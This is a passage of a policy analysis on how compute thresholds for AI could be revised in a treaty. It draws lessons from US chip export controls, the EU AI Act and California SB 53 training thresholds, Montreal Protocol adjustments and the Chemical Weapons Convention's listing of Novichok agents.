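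The second condition targeted chips for large training runs, which need fast links, but Nvidia could easily avoid it by slowing the link. The company's A100 chip was barely over the speed limit, at 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By November 2022, about a month after the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same speed but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a version of the H100 with a slower link, followed in March 2023. Its speed was more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it without a license because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions.

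BIS closed the gap a year after it issued the first rule. It announced the new limits on October 17, 2023, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), and they took effect on November 17. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the agency had learned of other chips nearly as useful for training AI models as the restricted ones. BIS dropped the link condition, kept the TPP limit of 4,800, and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the relevant silicon in square millimeters. A data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now fell under the strictest controls if its density was 5.92 or more.

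The density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimeters, so its density is about 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design in half, each half would have had a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800. But the area would also have halved, so the density would have stayed at 6.0 and each half would still have needed a license. To get below the density limit, a chipmaker has to use more silicon for the same performance, which raises the cost.

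BIS added a second tier for weaker data-center chips. It covered those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A company could sell these to China if it notified BIS first and the agency did not object within 25 days. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, were exempt below a TPP of 4,800. BIS wanted to keep the limits from reaching ordinary consumer products as those became faster, which had been the main problem with the computer limits of the 1990s.

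Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was also under these limits. Its TPP was about 2,370, just below 2,400, and its density was about 2.9, below 3.2.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | License for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
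| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 was much slower than the H100 at calculation, but it could move data to and from its memory faster, which matters a lot when people use a finished model. Neither TPP nor density measures the speed of this data movement. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a license after all, and three months later the government said it would grant such licenses.

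The 2023 rule also could not undo Nvidia's earlier deliveries. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Similarly, if the parties to a treaty took a year to close a loophole, they would still have to deal with any chips bought or models trained in the meantime.

BIS could move this fast because it put its rules into force before considering public comments. It received 43 comments on the chip provisions and other parts of the 2022 rule. Some companies complained that they had had no time to study the complicated text, and one asked for longer delays before future rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. A treaty that announced a lower compute limit months in advance would have the same problem, because developers could rush to finish large runs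 before the limit applied.

### Rules that changed with the government

After 2023, most of the changes had little to do with progress in hardware.

| Date | Change | Months since the previous step | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chip speed and links | – | New policy toward China |
| October 2023 | Density limit replaces the link condition | 12 | Chips designed to pass the first rule |
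| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing system | 15 | Policy |
| May 2025 | Government stops short of enforcing that system | 4 | New administration |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some sales to China | 8 | Policy |
| November 2026 | Limit on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad | 10 | Remote access and smuggling |

The Biden administration issued the worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in office. It would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), companies were then unsure which parts of the rule were still valid, because some parts restated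 older guidance. The government did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026.

In January 2026 BIS began to review applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and is about as fast, so its TPP is more than three times the 2022 limit. The rule changed because the government had become willing to consider allowing such sales, not because the chip had become less useful for AI.

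A treaty that gives each party a veto would be much harder to abandon this way. If the AI Diffusion Rule had been a joint commitment of the United States and China, the new administration would have had to get China's agreement to end it, break the treaty, or leave it. A government that wants a strict limit to outlast the next election might therefore accept a veto, even though it also makes later corrections harder.

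A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese companies could avoid it by renting computing power in other countries. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared this concern and asked for suggestions. The restriction came 37 months later, in the latest rule (November 16, 2026), even though no foreign government could have vetoed it. According to BIS (2026), the text was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so BIS, the technical agency, was not fully in charge of the revision.

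An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is the combined speed of about 760 H100s. The limit applies to a single site or to several linked ones. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already in place can come under it if their owner starts renting them to such customers. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. BIS will decide on applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

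The new limit is also fairly loose. Using 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed, 760 H100s can perform about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 117 days, more than twice what DeepSeek used to train V3. The limit will become even looser in effect as training methods improve.

None of the six steps changed a limit only to keep pace with faster chips. Even the 2023 revision responded to products that Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing rule. The United States also had less reason to keep adjusting the speed limit than it had with the computers of the 1990s. It wants to keep the best AI chips away from China, and a fixed limit of 4,800 excludes each new generation by a wider margin. The chip controls are therefore good evidence of how quickly one government can close a loophole, but weaker evidence of how well it would maintain a limit that had to fall every year.

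### The European training threshold

The European Union's rule is closer to what treaty drafters have in mind because it applies to training. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any risks to society at large, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A developer may argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission may apply the same duties to a model below it.

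Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission would do so by a delegated act, using a limited power that the EU's legislators have given it to change certain details of a law. Under Article 97, it consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council. They have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

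If neither Parliament nor the Council objects, the new threshold becomes law. Parliament can block it only with a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, and the Council only with a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of governments and their populations. A single government cannot block the threshold or opt out of it. Either Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold.

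The procedure resembles tacit acceptance in a treaty, and the Commission has used a similar one to update the EU's export control list within months. But only the Commission can propose a new threshold, and the words "when necessary" leave the timing largely to its judgment.

In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published advice from outside experts without endorsing it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They thought it should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number that officials could examine properly. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at various dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, so they could not tell whether the existing threshold would be inconvenient or unworkable.

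If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they will outgrow a single tenfold increase in the threshold in 17 to 20 months. Erben and colleagues suggested reviews twice a year, with each new threshold set high enough to allow for a doubling of training compute before the next review. Because a large run takes two to six months, they also wanted the authorities to publish an expected range for future thresholds, so that a developer would not find itself under new rules halfway through training.

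They also considered setting the threshold by formula, for example by keeping it at one-tenth of the largest known training run. This would need no negotiation, but it would ignore improvements in training methods, and companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose about their largest models. They eventually leaned toward continuous assessment by a permanent body with its own technical staff. A treaty organization could also do this, but it would depend on companies for information, and most of those companies would be in the two countries with the greatest interest in the result.

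Some of the advice would not apply to a treaty that bans training above the limit. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold to offset better methods only as a last resort, because a lower number would suddenly cover many older models. They would rather use other regulatory tools once a capability becomes available at lower levels of compute, but the parties to a ban would have fewer such tools. The parties could still apply a lower threshold only to models developed after a certain date, an option the experts mention.

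The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice, a set of guidelines for complying with the Act, also warned that 10²⁵ FLOP might soon stop being a suitable threshold, in a statement included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the strictest duties. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 several EU governments were also asking for an updated threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one.

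The threshold still appears to be 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026, more than two years after the Commission received the power to change it by a route meant to be quicker than full legislation. In that time, the EU amended the AI Act itself through legislation, which took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to entry into force on July 27, 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), the amendments mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that serve as safety components in other products.

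The Commission may have had sensible reasons to wait. Raising the threshold would release some developers from their duties just as the rules were starting to apply, and frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan. An outdated presumption also does limited harm, since officials can exempt or add individual models. Still, the delay shows that even without a veto, someone has to want a change enough to start the procedure. Governments could put off an awkward decision in the same way under a treaty that decides by majority vote.

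### A yearly review in California

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the executive order that Trump revoked. The total includes the original training run and any later training of the model. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. The strictest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This revenue condition makes an outdated threshold less of a problem, because a small company that crosses the threshold as computing gets cheaper does not take on the strictest duties.

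California counts "integer or floating-point operations," whereas the EU counts only floating-point operations. If developers began to train models with integer arithmetic, much of that work might fall outside the European threshold. The Commission can clearly change the number of operations by delegated act, but it is less clear that it could change the unit the same way.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the threshold. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. Only the legislature can change the threshold, by passing a new law, and it could ignore the department's advice. The European Commission can change its own threshold but has no deadline for deciding whether to do so.

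## The Montreal Protocol's adjustments to ozone limits

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty limiting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a regular review, like California's, and a quick way to change its limits, like the European Commission's. Its parties have repeatedly lowered those limits without ratifying an amendment each time, so the protocol is a better guide to lowering a training threshold than the export control groups, whose computer limits mostly rose.

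### Adjustments and amendments

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In the 1970s scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of these and similar chemicals each party may produce and consume, usually as a percentage of its own level in a base year. Some chemicals do more damage per ton than others, so the parties multiply each tonnage by an ozone-depletion value. The value is 1 for CFC-11 and 0.055 for HCFC-22, a later refrigerant, so about 18 tons of HCFC-22 count as much as one ton of CFC-11. H100-equivalents would similarly let a limit on chip clusters count different chips in one unit.

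Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust both the reduction schedules and the ozone-depletion values of chemicals already on the treaty's lists. The parties must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it, and they must first make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed countries support it. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and takes effect six months after the UN secretary-general notifies the parties, unless they have chosen another date.

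Suppose 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote. An adjustment needs at least 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. Twenty developed countries, with only 13 percent of the votes, could therefore block it.

The parties added these two majorities in 1990. The original text, *Article 2* on the website of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The change, in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), took power from the largest consumers and gave developing countries a collective veto. If a compute treaty similarly required the majority to represent at least half of the parties' total computing power, any state with more than half of the total could block a change alone.

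To add a chemical to the treaty, the parties need an amendment.

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Schedules and ozone-depletion values for listed chemicals | Any part of the treaty, including the list of chemicals |
| Vote if consensus fails | Two-thirds, with majorities of developing and developed countries | Two-thirds |
| Ratification | Not necessary | Necessary |
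| Parties it binds | All | Only those that ratify it |

The 1987 text also required the parties to freeze CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then reduce it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. The last cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A deadlock would therefore have produced the stricter limit, whereas a deadlock over lowering an AI training threshold by consensus leaves the old threshold in force. The rule was never tested, because the parties adopted a faster schedule well before 1998.

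### Seven rounds of adjustments

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from seven meetings.

| Meeting | Adopted | In force | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | June 1990 | March 1991 | Faster cuts in CFCs and halons, which are used in fire extinguishers |
| Copenhagen | November 1992 | September 1993 | End of CFCs in developed countries moved to 1996 |
| Vienna | December 1995 | August 1996 for most changes | Lower cap on HCFCs, the main replacements for CFCs |
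| Montreal | September 1997 | June 1998 | End of methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developed countries set for 2005 |
| Beijing | December 1999 | July 2000 | Less extra production for developing countries' needs |
| Montreal | September 2007 | May 2008 | End of HCFCs moved forward by ten years |
| Quito | November 2018 | June 2019 | Exceptions to the HCFC ban |

Adjustments took between seven and ten months to become binding, because the six-month wait starts only when the UN sends its notice. If the compute needed for a capability fell threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 1.9 to 2.5 in that time. The parties to a compute treaty could offset this by setting the new limit lower, or choose an earlier date for it to take effect, as Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol allows.

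The early rounds of adjustments made large changes. In June 1990 the parties added methyl chloroform, a solvent, and gave developed countries until 2005 to phase it out. Less than two and a half years later, they moved the date to 1996. Five of the seven rounds took place in the treaty's first 11 years. The sixth came almost eight years later, and the seventh came 11 years after that.

### How the limit on HCFCs fell

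HCFCs damage the ozone layer less than CFCs, and manufacturers adopted them as a temporary replacement. In 1992 the parties added HCFCs to the treaty and capped each developed country's consumption at its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1 percent of its 1989 CFC consumption, both weighted by ozone-depletion value. In 1995 the parties cut the 3.1 percent to 2.8 percent, as UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records.

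For a country that consumed 100,000 weighted tons of CFCs and 1,000 of HCFCs in 1989, the cap thus fell from 4,100 tons to 3,800. The 2007 adjustment then lowered it to 950 tons from 2010, 380 from 2015 and zero from 2020, though the country may use 19 tons a year until 2030 to service existing equipment. The next table gives the percentages from UNEP's *Annex III* (2007). For developing countries, the baseline is their average level in 2009 and 2010.

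| From January 1 | Developed countries, percentage of cap | Developing countries, percentage of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 25 | No limit yet |
| 2013 | 25 | 100 |
| 2015 | 10 | 90 |
| 2020 | 0, plus 0.5 for servicing until 2030 | 65 |
| 2025 | 0, plus 0.5 for servicing until 2030 | 32.5 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0, plus an average of 2.5 for servicing until 2040 |

The parties can also use adjustments to correct the unit of measurement. In 1995 they lowered the ozone-depletion potential of methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. This didn't affect the percentage cuts, because the new value applied to both the base year and later years. It would have mattered if methyl bromide had shared a limit with other chemicals, since a country could then have used more of it within the same total. A similar power in a compute treaty would let the parties change how they count low-precision operations without amending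 the main text, but they would have to check that the new count didn't in effect raise the limit.

### The expert panels

Article 2(9) requires the parties to base adjustments on expert assessments. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the state of the ozone layer, and the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what ultraviolet radiation does to people and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel examines which replacements are available and what they cost. The first reports appeared in 1989, in time for the London meeting, and the panels now produce a full assessment every four years.

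At the 2007 meeting, the science panel reported that ozone levels had stopped falling but that the date of recovery was uncertain. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007), the technology panel recommended a faster phase-out of HCFCs, but one of its experts said the panel had not examined the cost-effectiveness of the alternatives. The reports gave governments shared evidence, though they left some questions about cost unsettled.

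The parties do not have to follow the experts' advice. In 2006 every country that challenged the recommended exemptions for methyl bromide received larger exemptions for some uses than the experts had advised. A year later, the large producers and consumers received less than advised. An assessment also does not force anyone to propose an adjustment. The panels have continued their four-year cycle since 2007, but UNEP's list contains no stricter schedule after that year.

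Scientists can also measure these chemicals in the air, so the parties can check what governments report. In November 2025 the parties argued about gaps between such measurements and reported emissions of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Experts assessing a training threshold would have no comparable way to check what developers told them.

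### The 2007 deal and the unused vote

When governments first discussed a faster phase-out of HCFCs, around 2001, developing countries strongly opposed it. By 2007 governments had made six proposals, including one from the United States and a joint one from Argentina and Brazil. They disagreed mainly over money, the base years and the size of the cuts. A small group of countries negotiated in private for four days and reached a compromise a few hours before the meeting ended.

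Developing countries got base years of 2009 and 2010, later than the United States had proposed, which helped those whose consumption was still growing. In exchange, they accepted larger cuts. The parties also agreed that the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs, would have enough money to cover all the costs of the new schedule. China, the largest producer of HCFCs and the main opponent of faster cuts, agreed after it received commitments on funding and access to alternatives. Russia, which could not get money from the fund, complained about the difficulty but did not try to block the deal.

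The parties appear never to have used the two-thirds vote to adopt an adjustment. The possibility of a vote may still have influenced the talks, as Bélanger and Morin suggest happens in many treaties. To block the HCFC adjustment, China would have needed about half of the developing countries on its side. But the Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the deal to money, alternatives and the climate benefits of ending HCFCs, and does not mention fear of a vote. Even if China had been outvoted, the other governments would have relied on it to close its own factories, so they had good reason to seek its consent even though they did not legally need it.

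A fallback vote also does not guarantee a decision. In 2005 the European Community proposed a change to the methyl bromide schedule for developing countries, and the parties postponed the discussion. Even when a majority can change a limit, governments that value consensus can leave it unchanged for years.

### The Kigali Amendment

HFCs, another group of replacements for CFCs, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. They were not on the treaty's lists, so limiting them required an amendment, which governments adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. The amendment requires most developed countries to cut their HFC consumption to 15 percent of a baseline by 2036, and most developing countries to cut theirs to 20 percent by 2045.

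Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), the amendment could not take effect until at least 20 parties had ratified it, and no earlier than January 1, 2019. The United Nations' *Proposition de corrections d'ajustements au protocole susmentionné* (2009) dates the official notice of the HCFC adjustment to November 14, 2007, so the six months ended in mid-May 2008.

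| | HCFC adjustment | Kigali Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proposal | By March 2007 | 2009 |
| Adoption | September 21, 2007 | October 15, 2016 |
| Legal effect | May 14, 2008 | January 1, 2019 |
| Time from proposal to effect | About 14 months | Almost ten years |
| Time from adoption to effect | 8 months | 26 months |
| Parties bound at first | All | Those that had ratified |

The totals exaggerate the difference between the procedures. Governments had argued about HCFCs for about six years before the 2007 meeting, while the Kigali Amendment covered a new group of chemicals for a new purpose. Its negotiators also chose the 2019 date. Comparing adjustments and amendments from the same meeting is fairer. According to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*, the London adjustments took effect in 1991 and the London Amendment in 1992. For the other three meetings that adopted both, the adjustments took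 effect one or two years before the amendments.

The larger difference was in how many states the changes bound. By September 2007 the treaty had 191 parties, but only 178 had ratified the 1992 amendment, 157 the 1997 amendment and 132 the 1999 amendment. It took until 2014, 24 years after the first amendment, for all the parties to ratify the first four. Without trade restrictions, some might never have done so. Parties must stop trading a listed chemical with a state that has not accepted the limits on it, so a state that stays outside an amendment can lose suppliers and customers. For HFCs, this rule takes effect in 2033 if at least 70 parties have ratified the amendment that limits them.

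The Kigali Amendment also extended the quick adjustment procedure to HFCs. The parties can now use it to change the HFC reduction schedules and the global warming potential assigned to each gas. They need the slower amendment procedure only once for each group of chemicals, but an adjustment cannot bind a state to limits on a group it has not accepted. If a compute treaty at first covered only training thresholds, the parties could therefore wait years for a limit on inference, even if they could change the training thresholds in months.

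### Whether later decisions become American law

An adjustment binds states under international law, but companies obey domestic law. The United States faced this problem after the parties adjusted the schedule for methyl bromide in 1997. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 metric tons for 2005. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and held an extra meeting in March 2004, where they allowed 8,942 tons, including 1,283 tons from existing stocks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorized the full amount.

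The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the parties' decisions required the EPA to take full account of existing stocks, which appeared to be at least as large as the whole exemption. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected the claim in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The judges held that the decisions were political commitments, which governments could enforce through negotiation but federal courts could not. If the decisions were law, they reasoned, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's approval. They said that if the United States joined a fuel-saving treaty with Germany and France, and the members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, that agreement would not change American traffic law.

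The ruling does not settle the status of adjustments. Both sides agreed that the decisions in the case were not adjustments, and the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, treats adjustments differently by defining the Montreal Protocol to include any the parties have adopted. Defenders of an adjustment could argue that the Senate approved the procedure when it ratified the treaty and that Congress then wrote the results into the law. A company challenging one could reply that the court's concern applies to adjustments too, since they let the parties change American rules at an international meeting without a new vote in Congress.

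Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide. In 1998 it ordered the EPA to follow the treaty's schedule as it stood on October 21 of that year, and not to impose a stricter one. If the parties had later tightened the schedule, the change would have bound the United States internationally, but binding American companies would have required a new law. Similarly, if Congress wrote a training threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP into law and the parties then lowered the limit to 10²³, an American developer might still be free to train up to the old limit until Congress changed the law.

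### Substitutes, producers and the direction of change

The adjustment procedure worked much better for some chemicals than for others. When governments signed the treaty, CFCs had no obvious cheap replacement and manufacturers were reluctant to accept limits. But a few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the prospect of a phase-out gave them a reason to develop new products to sell to the same customers. As replacements appeared, governments could replace the target of a 50 percent cut by 1998 with a complete phase-out by 1996.

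Many farmers who injected methyl bromide into the soil before planting had no comparable replacement for it. The parties set an end date for it by the same procedure, but then allowed many exemptions. These still totaled about 7,500 tons for 2008 and 4,400 tons for 2009, years after the official end in developed countries. Governments can use a quick procedure to add a strict limit to a treaty, but they will look for exceptions if the limit is too costly to meet.

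Compute production is as concentrated as CFC production was, since one company makes nearly all advanced AI chips. But while a refrigerator works as well with a chemical that doesn't damage the ozone layer, a developer who wants the most capable model has no harmless substitute for a large training run. The nearest equivalent is a more efficient training method, which lets developers build dangerous models with less compute than the limit allows. The Multilateral Fund would also be hard to copy, because money can pay for new factory equipment but may not persuade a government that fears falling behind a military rival to accept limits.

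The parties to the Montreal Protocol also mostly agreed on the direction of change and argued about speed and cost. The main exception among the seven rounds is the 2018 adjustment, which let the parties permit HCFCs in developed countries for uses they consider essential (UNEP's *Annex I* has the wording). It took effect in just over seven months, about as fast as the adjustments that tightened limits. Article 2(9) applies equally to stricter and looser limits, so governments that wanted larger training runs could also use the same rule in a compute treaty.

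## The Chemical Weapons Convention's changes to its lists of chemicals

The parties to the Montreal Protocol must adopt an adjustment at a meeting. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty with 193 parties, a technical change can instead become binding if no party objects within 90 days. An objection sends the change to a conference of all the parties, which can vote on it. Even so, the treaty's lists of chemicals stayed the same from 1997 to 2020, and the first change to them took almost 20 months.

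### A slow route and a quick one

Article XV sets out the treaty's rules for changes. To amend the main text, a state first needs a third of the parties (65 of 193) to support considering its proposal. The parties then hold a special conference, where the amendment passes if a majority of all parties votes for it and none votes against. It takes effect thirty days after every state that voted for it has ratified it, and then binds all parties, including those that abstained or stayed away. A government can therefore block an amendment by voting no, or by voting yes and never ratifying.

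The quick route is for purely administrative or technical changes to the annexes. A state sends its proposal to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections. The director-general has 60 days to evaluate the consequences. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, has 90 days to recommend that the parties adopt or reject the proposal. If no party objects in the next 90 days, the recommendation is final. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it, so an undisputed change takes about a year. It binds all parties, without ratification or a right to opt out.

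If a party objects, the yearly Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session. Delegates try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide after a 24-hour delay. McLeish reports in *Chemical arms control and disarmament* that the Conference adopted its budget this way in November 2019 over Russian and Chinese opposition, by 106 votes to 19 with 17 abstentions. Since abstentions don't count, 84 votes would have been enough. A single objection therefore only delays a change, whereas in the draft AI treaty that borrows the 90-day period, it defeats the amendment.

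### Who decides what is technical

One state can block a proposed change unless the change counts as "technical," a word Article XV does not define. The article requires all changes to the Annex on Chemicals, which contains the lists, to take the quick route for technical changes. It bars changes to the rules for challenge inspections, which one party can demand of another, from that route. In other cases the Council judges whether a proposal is technical, and if a party objects, the Conference decides. Two-thirds of the voting states can therefore classify a change as technical even if the rest consider it political.

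A 2004 case shows how far governments can stretch the term. The treaty let parties convert chemical weapons plants to peaceful uses only until April 2003. Libya joined in February 2004 and wanted to make vaccines and medicines at its former weapons plant in Rabta. Reopening an expired deadline gives a state a new right, which is arguably more than a technical matter. In July, American diplomats were counting on a legal paper, still being prepared, to reassure other delegations, according to a US cable published by the New Zealand news site Scoop. India and Pakistan had concerns, and Russia held out the longest, according to another cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

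The Council unanimously recommended the change in October, and the OPCW (2005) announced in January that it was in force. Those three months match the 90-day silence period. The usual 180-day wait evidently did not apply, because the Council or the Conference can choose another period under Article XV.

The parties to a compute treaty could avoid this argument by stating in the treaty that the quick route covers the training threshold. But governments that feared being outvoted might insist on excluding it, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention excludes its rules on challenge inspections from its own quick route.

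### The missing nerve agents

The treaty's lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors may check. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals, such as sarin, that have few or no uses except as weapons. Until 2020 it did not include the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to list them. They feared that a listing would expose their intelligence sources and tell other states about a new kind of weapon.

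On March 4, 2018, the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. That summer a woman in nearby Amesbury died after spraying herself with the same agent from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement. In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, defined broadly so that a small change to a molecule would not take it off the list. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) puts the number of possible structures in these families at about 300 billion, even without counting ring-shaped variants.

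Russia responded by proposing five groups of chemicals. Two were much narrower versions of the families in the joint proposal, and a third contained one additional Novichok. The fourth consisted of certain carbamates, which the United States had studied as possible weapons during the Cold War but never weaponized. The fifth consisted of 14 formaldoximes, which some publications had linked to Novichoks. The director-general found that the formaldoximes did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

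| Step | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | October 16, 2018 | November 29, 2018 |
| Director-general's evaluation | December 14, 2018 | January 29, 2019 |
| Council's decision | January 14, 2019: recommended | February 25, 2019: not recommended |
| Objection | April 9, 2019, by Russia | April 9, 2019, by Burundi |
| Revision | None | September 24, 2019: formaldoximes dropped |
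| Adoption by the Conference | November 27, 2019 | November 27, 2019 |
| Legal effect | June 7, 2020 | June 7, 2020 |

The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not call for a vote, which McLeish's *Use of novichok agents* describes as largely symbolic. Russia formally objected 85 days later, shortly before the deadline. Its foreign ministry called the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view," according to Sanders-Zakre's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*. The silence rule also applies to rejections, so Burundi's objection stopped the rejection of Russia's package from taking effect.

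The joint proposal took 600 days to become binding, and 27 months passed between the Salisbury attack and the new listing. Without Russia's objection, the change could have taken effect in about mid-October 2019, nearly eight months earlier than it did. If the compute needed for a capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of six in 600 days and by half in those eight months. But the undisputed part of the procedure took about 12 months, longer than the delay Russia caused, so a compute treaty could save more time by shortening the fixed waiting periods than by preventing objections.

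### Why Russia joined the consensus

In April 2019 Russia suggested merging the two proposals, but the sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. The four governments continued to consult, and in September Russia dropped the formaldoximes from its proposal. In November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus with one stroke of the gavel. The formal proceedings took a few seconds and ended in applause, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). Each decision also states that its proposal met the treaty's test for a technical change.

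Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* attributes Russia's change of position to the other states accepting its alternative list. Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, said that the United States should have reported the newly listed chemicals it had produced in the 1970s and 1980s, according to a Russian media story archived in News Sniffer's *‘We didn’t forget how to negotiate’*. Listing the carbamates let Russia present the outcome as a rebuke to both sides.

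The sponsors gave up little in this concession. Britain had no serious objection to the other four groups in February, and Canada said in March that its talks with Russia had already shown "a path to consensus." Russia could probably have reached much the same deal nine months earlier if it had dropped the formaldoximes then.

If Russia had forced a vote on the schedules, it would also probably have lost on the joint proposal, and it might have lost its own additions. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Russia recognized it could not win support for the formaldoximes. It also had few allies in the contested budget vote two days after the adoption.

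Finally, the listing required little of Russia. It did not blame anyone for the Salisbury attack, and the official text does not use the word "Novichok." Parties do not have to declare dismantled facilities that once worked with the new chemicals. In April 2018 Russia had announced that it would demolish the research center at Shikhany, where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichoks originated. The treaty already banned these chemicals as weapons, so Russia gave up no legal right by agreeing to list them. By contrast, a government that accepted a lower training threshold would give up something it had been free to do, so it would have a much stronger reason to refuse consent.

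A majority that can outvote a state may still need its cooperation, as with China's factories under the Montreal Protocol. In June 2018 the parties voted to create a team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, Iran and Syria called the decision illegitimate, and Syria refused to give the team's coordinator a visa. If the parties to a compute treaty outvoted the United States or China, that country could likewise refuse to admit inspectors to its data centers, which are among the world's largest.

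### The ban behind the lists

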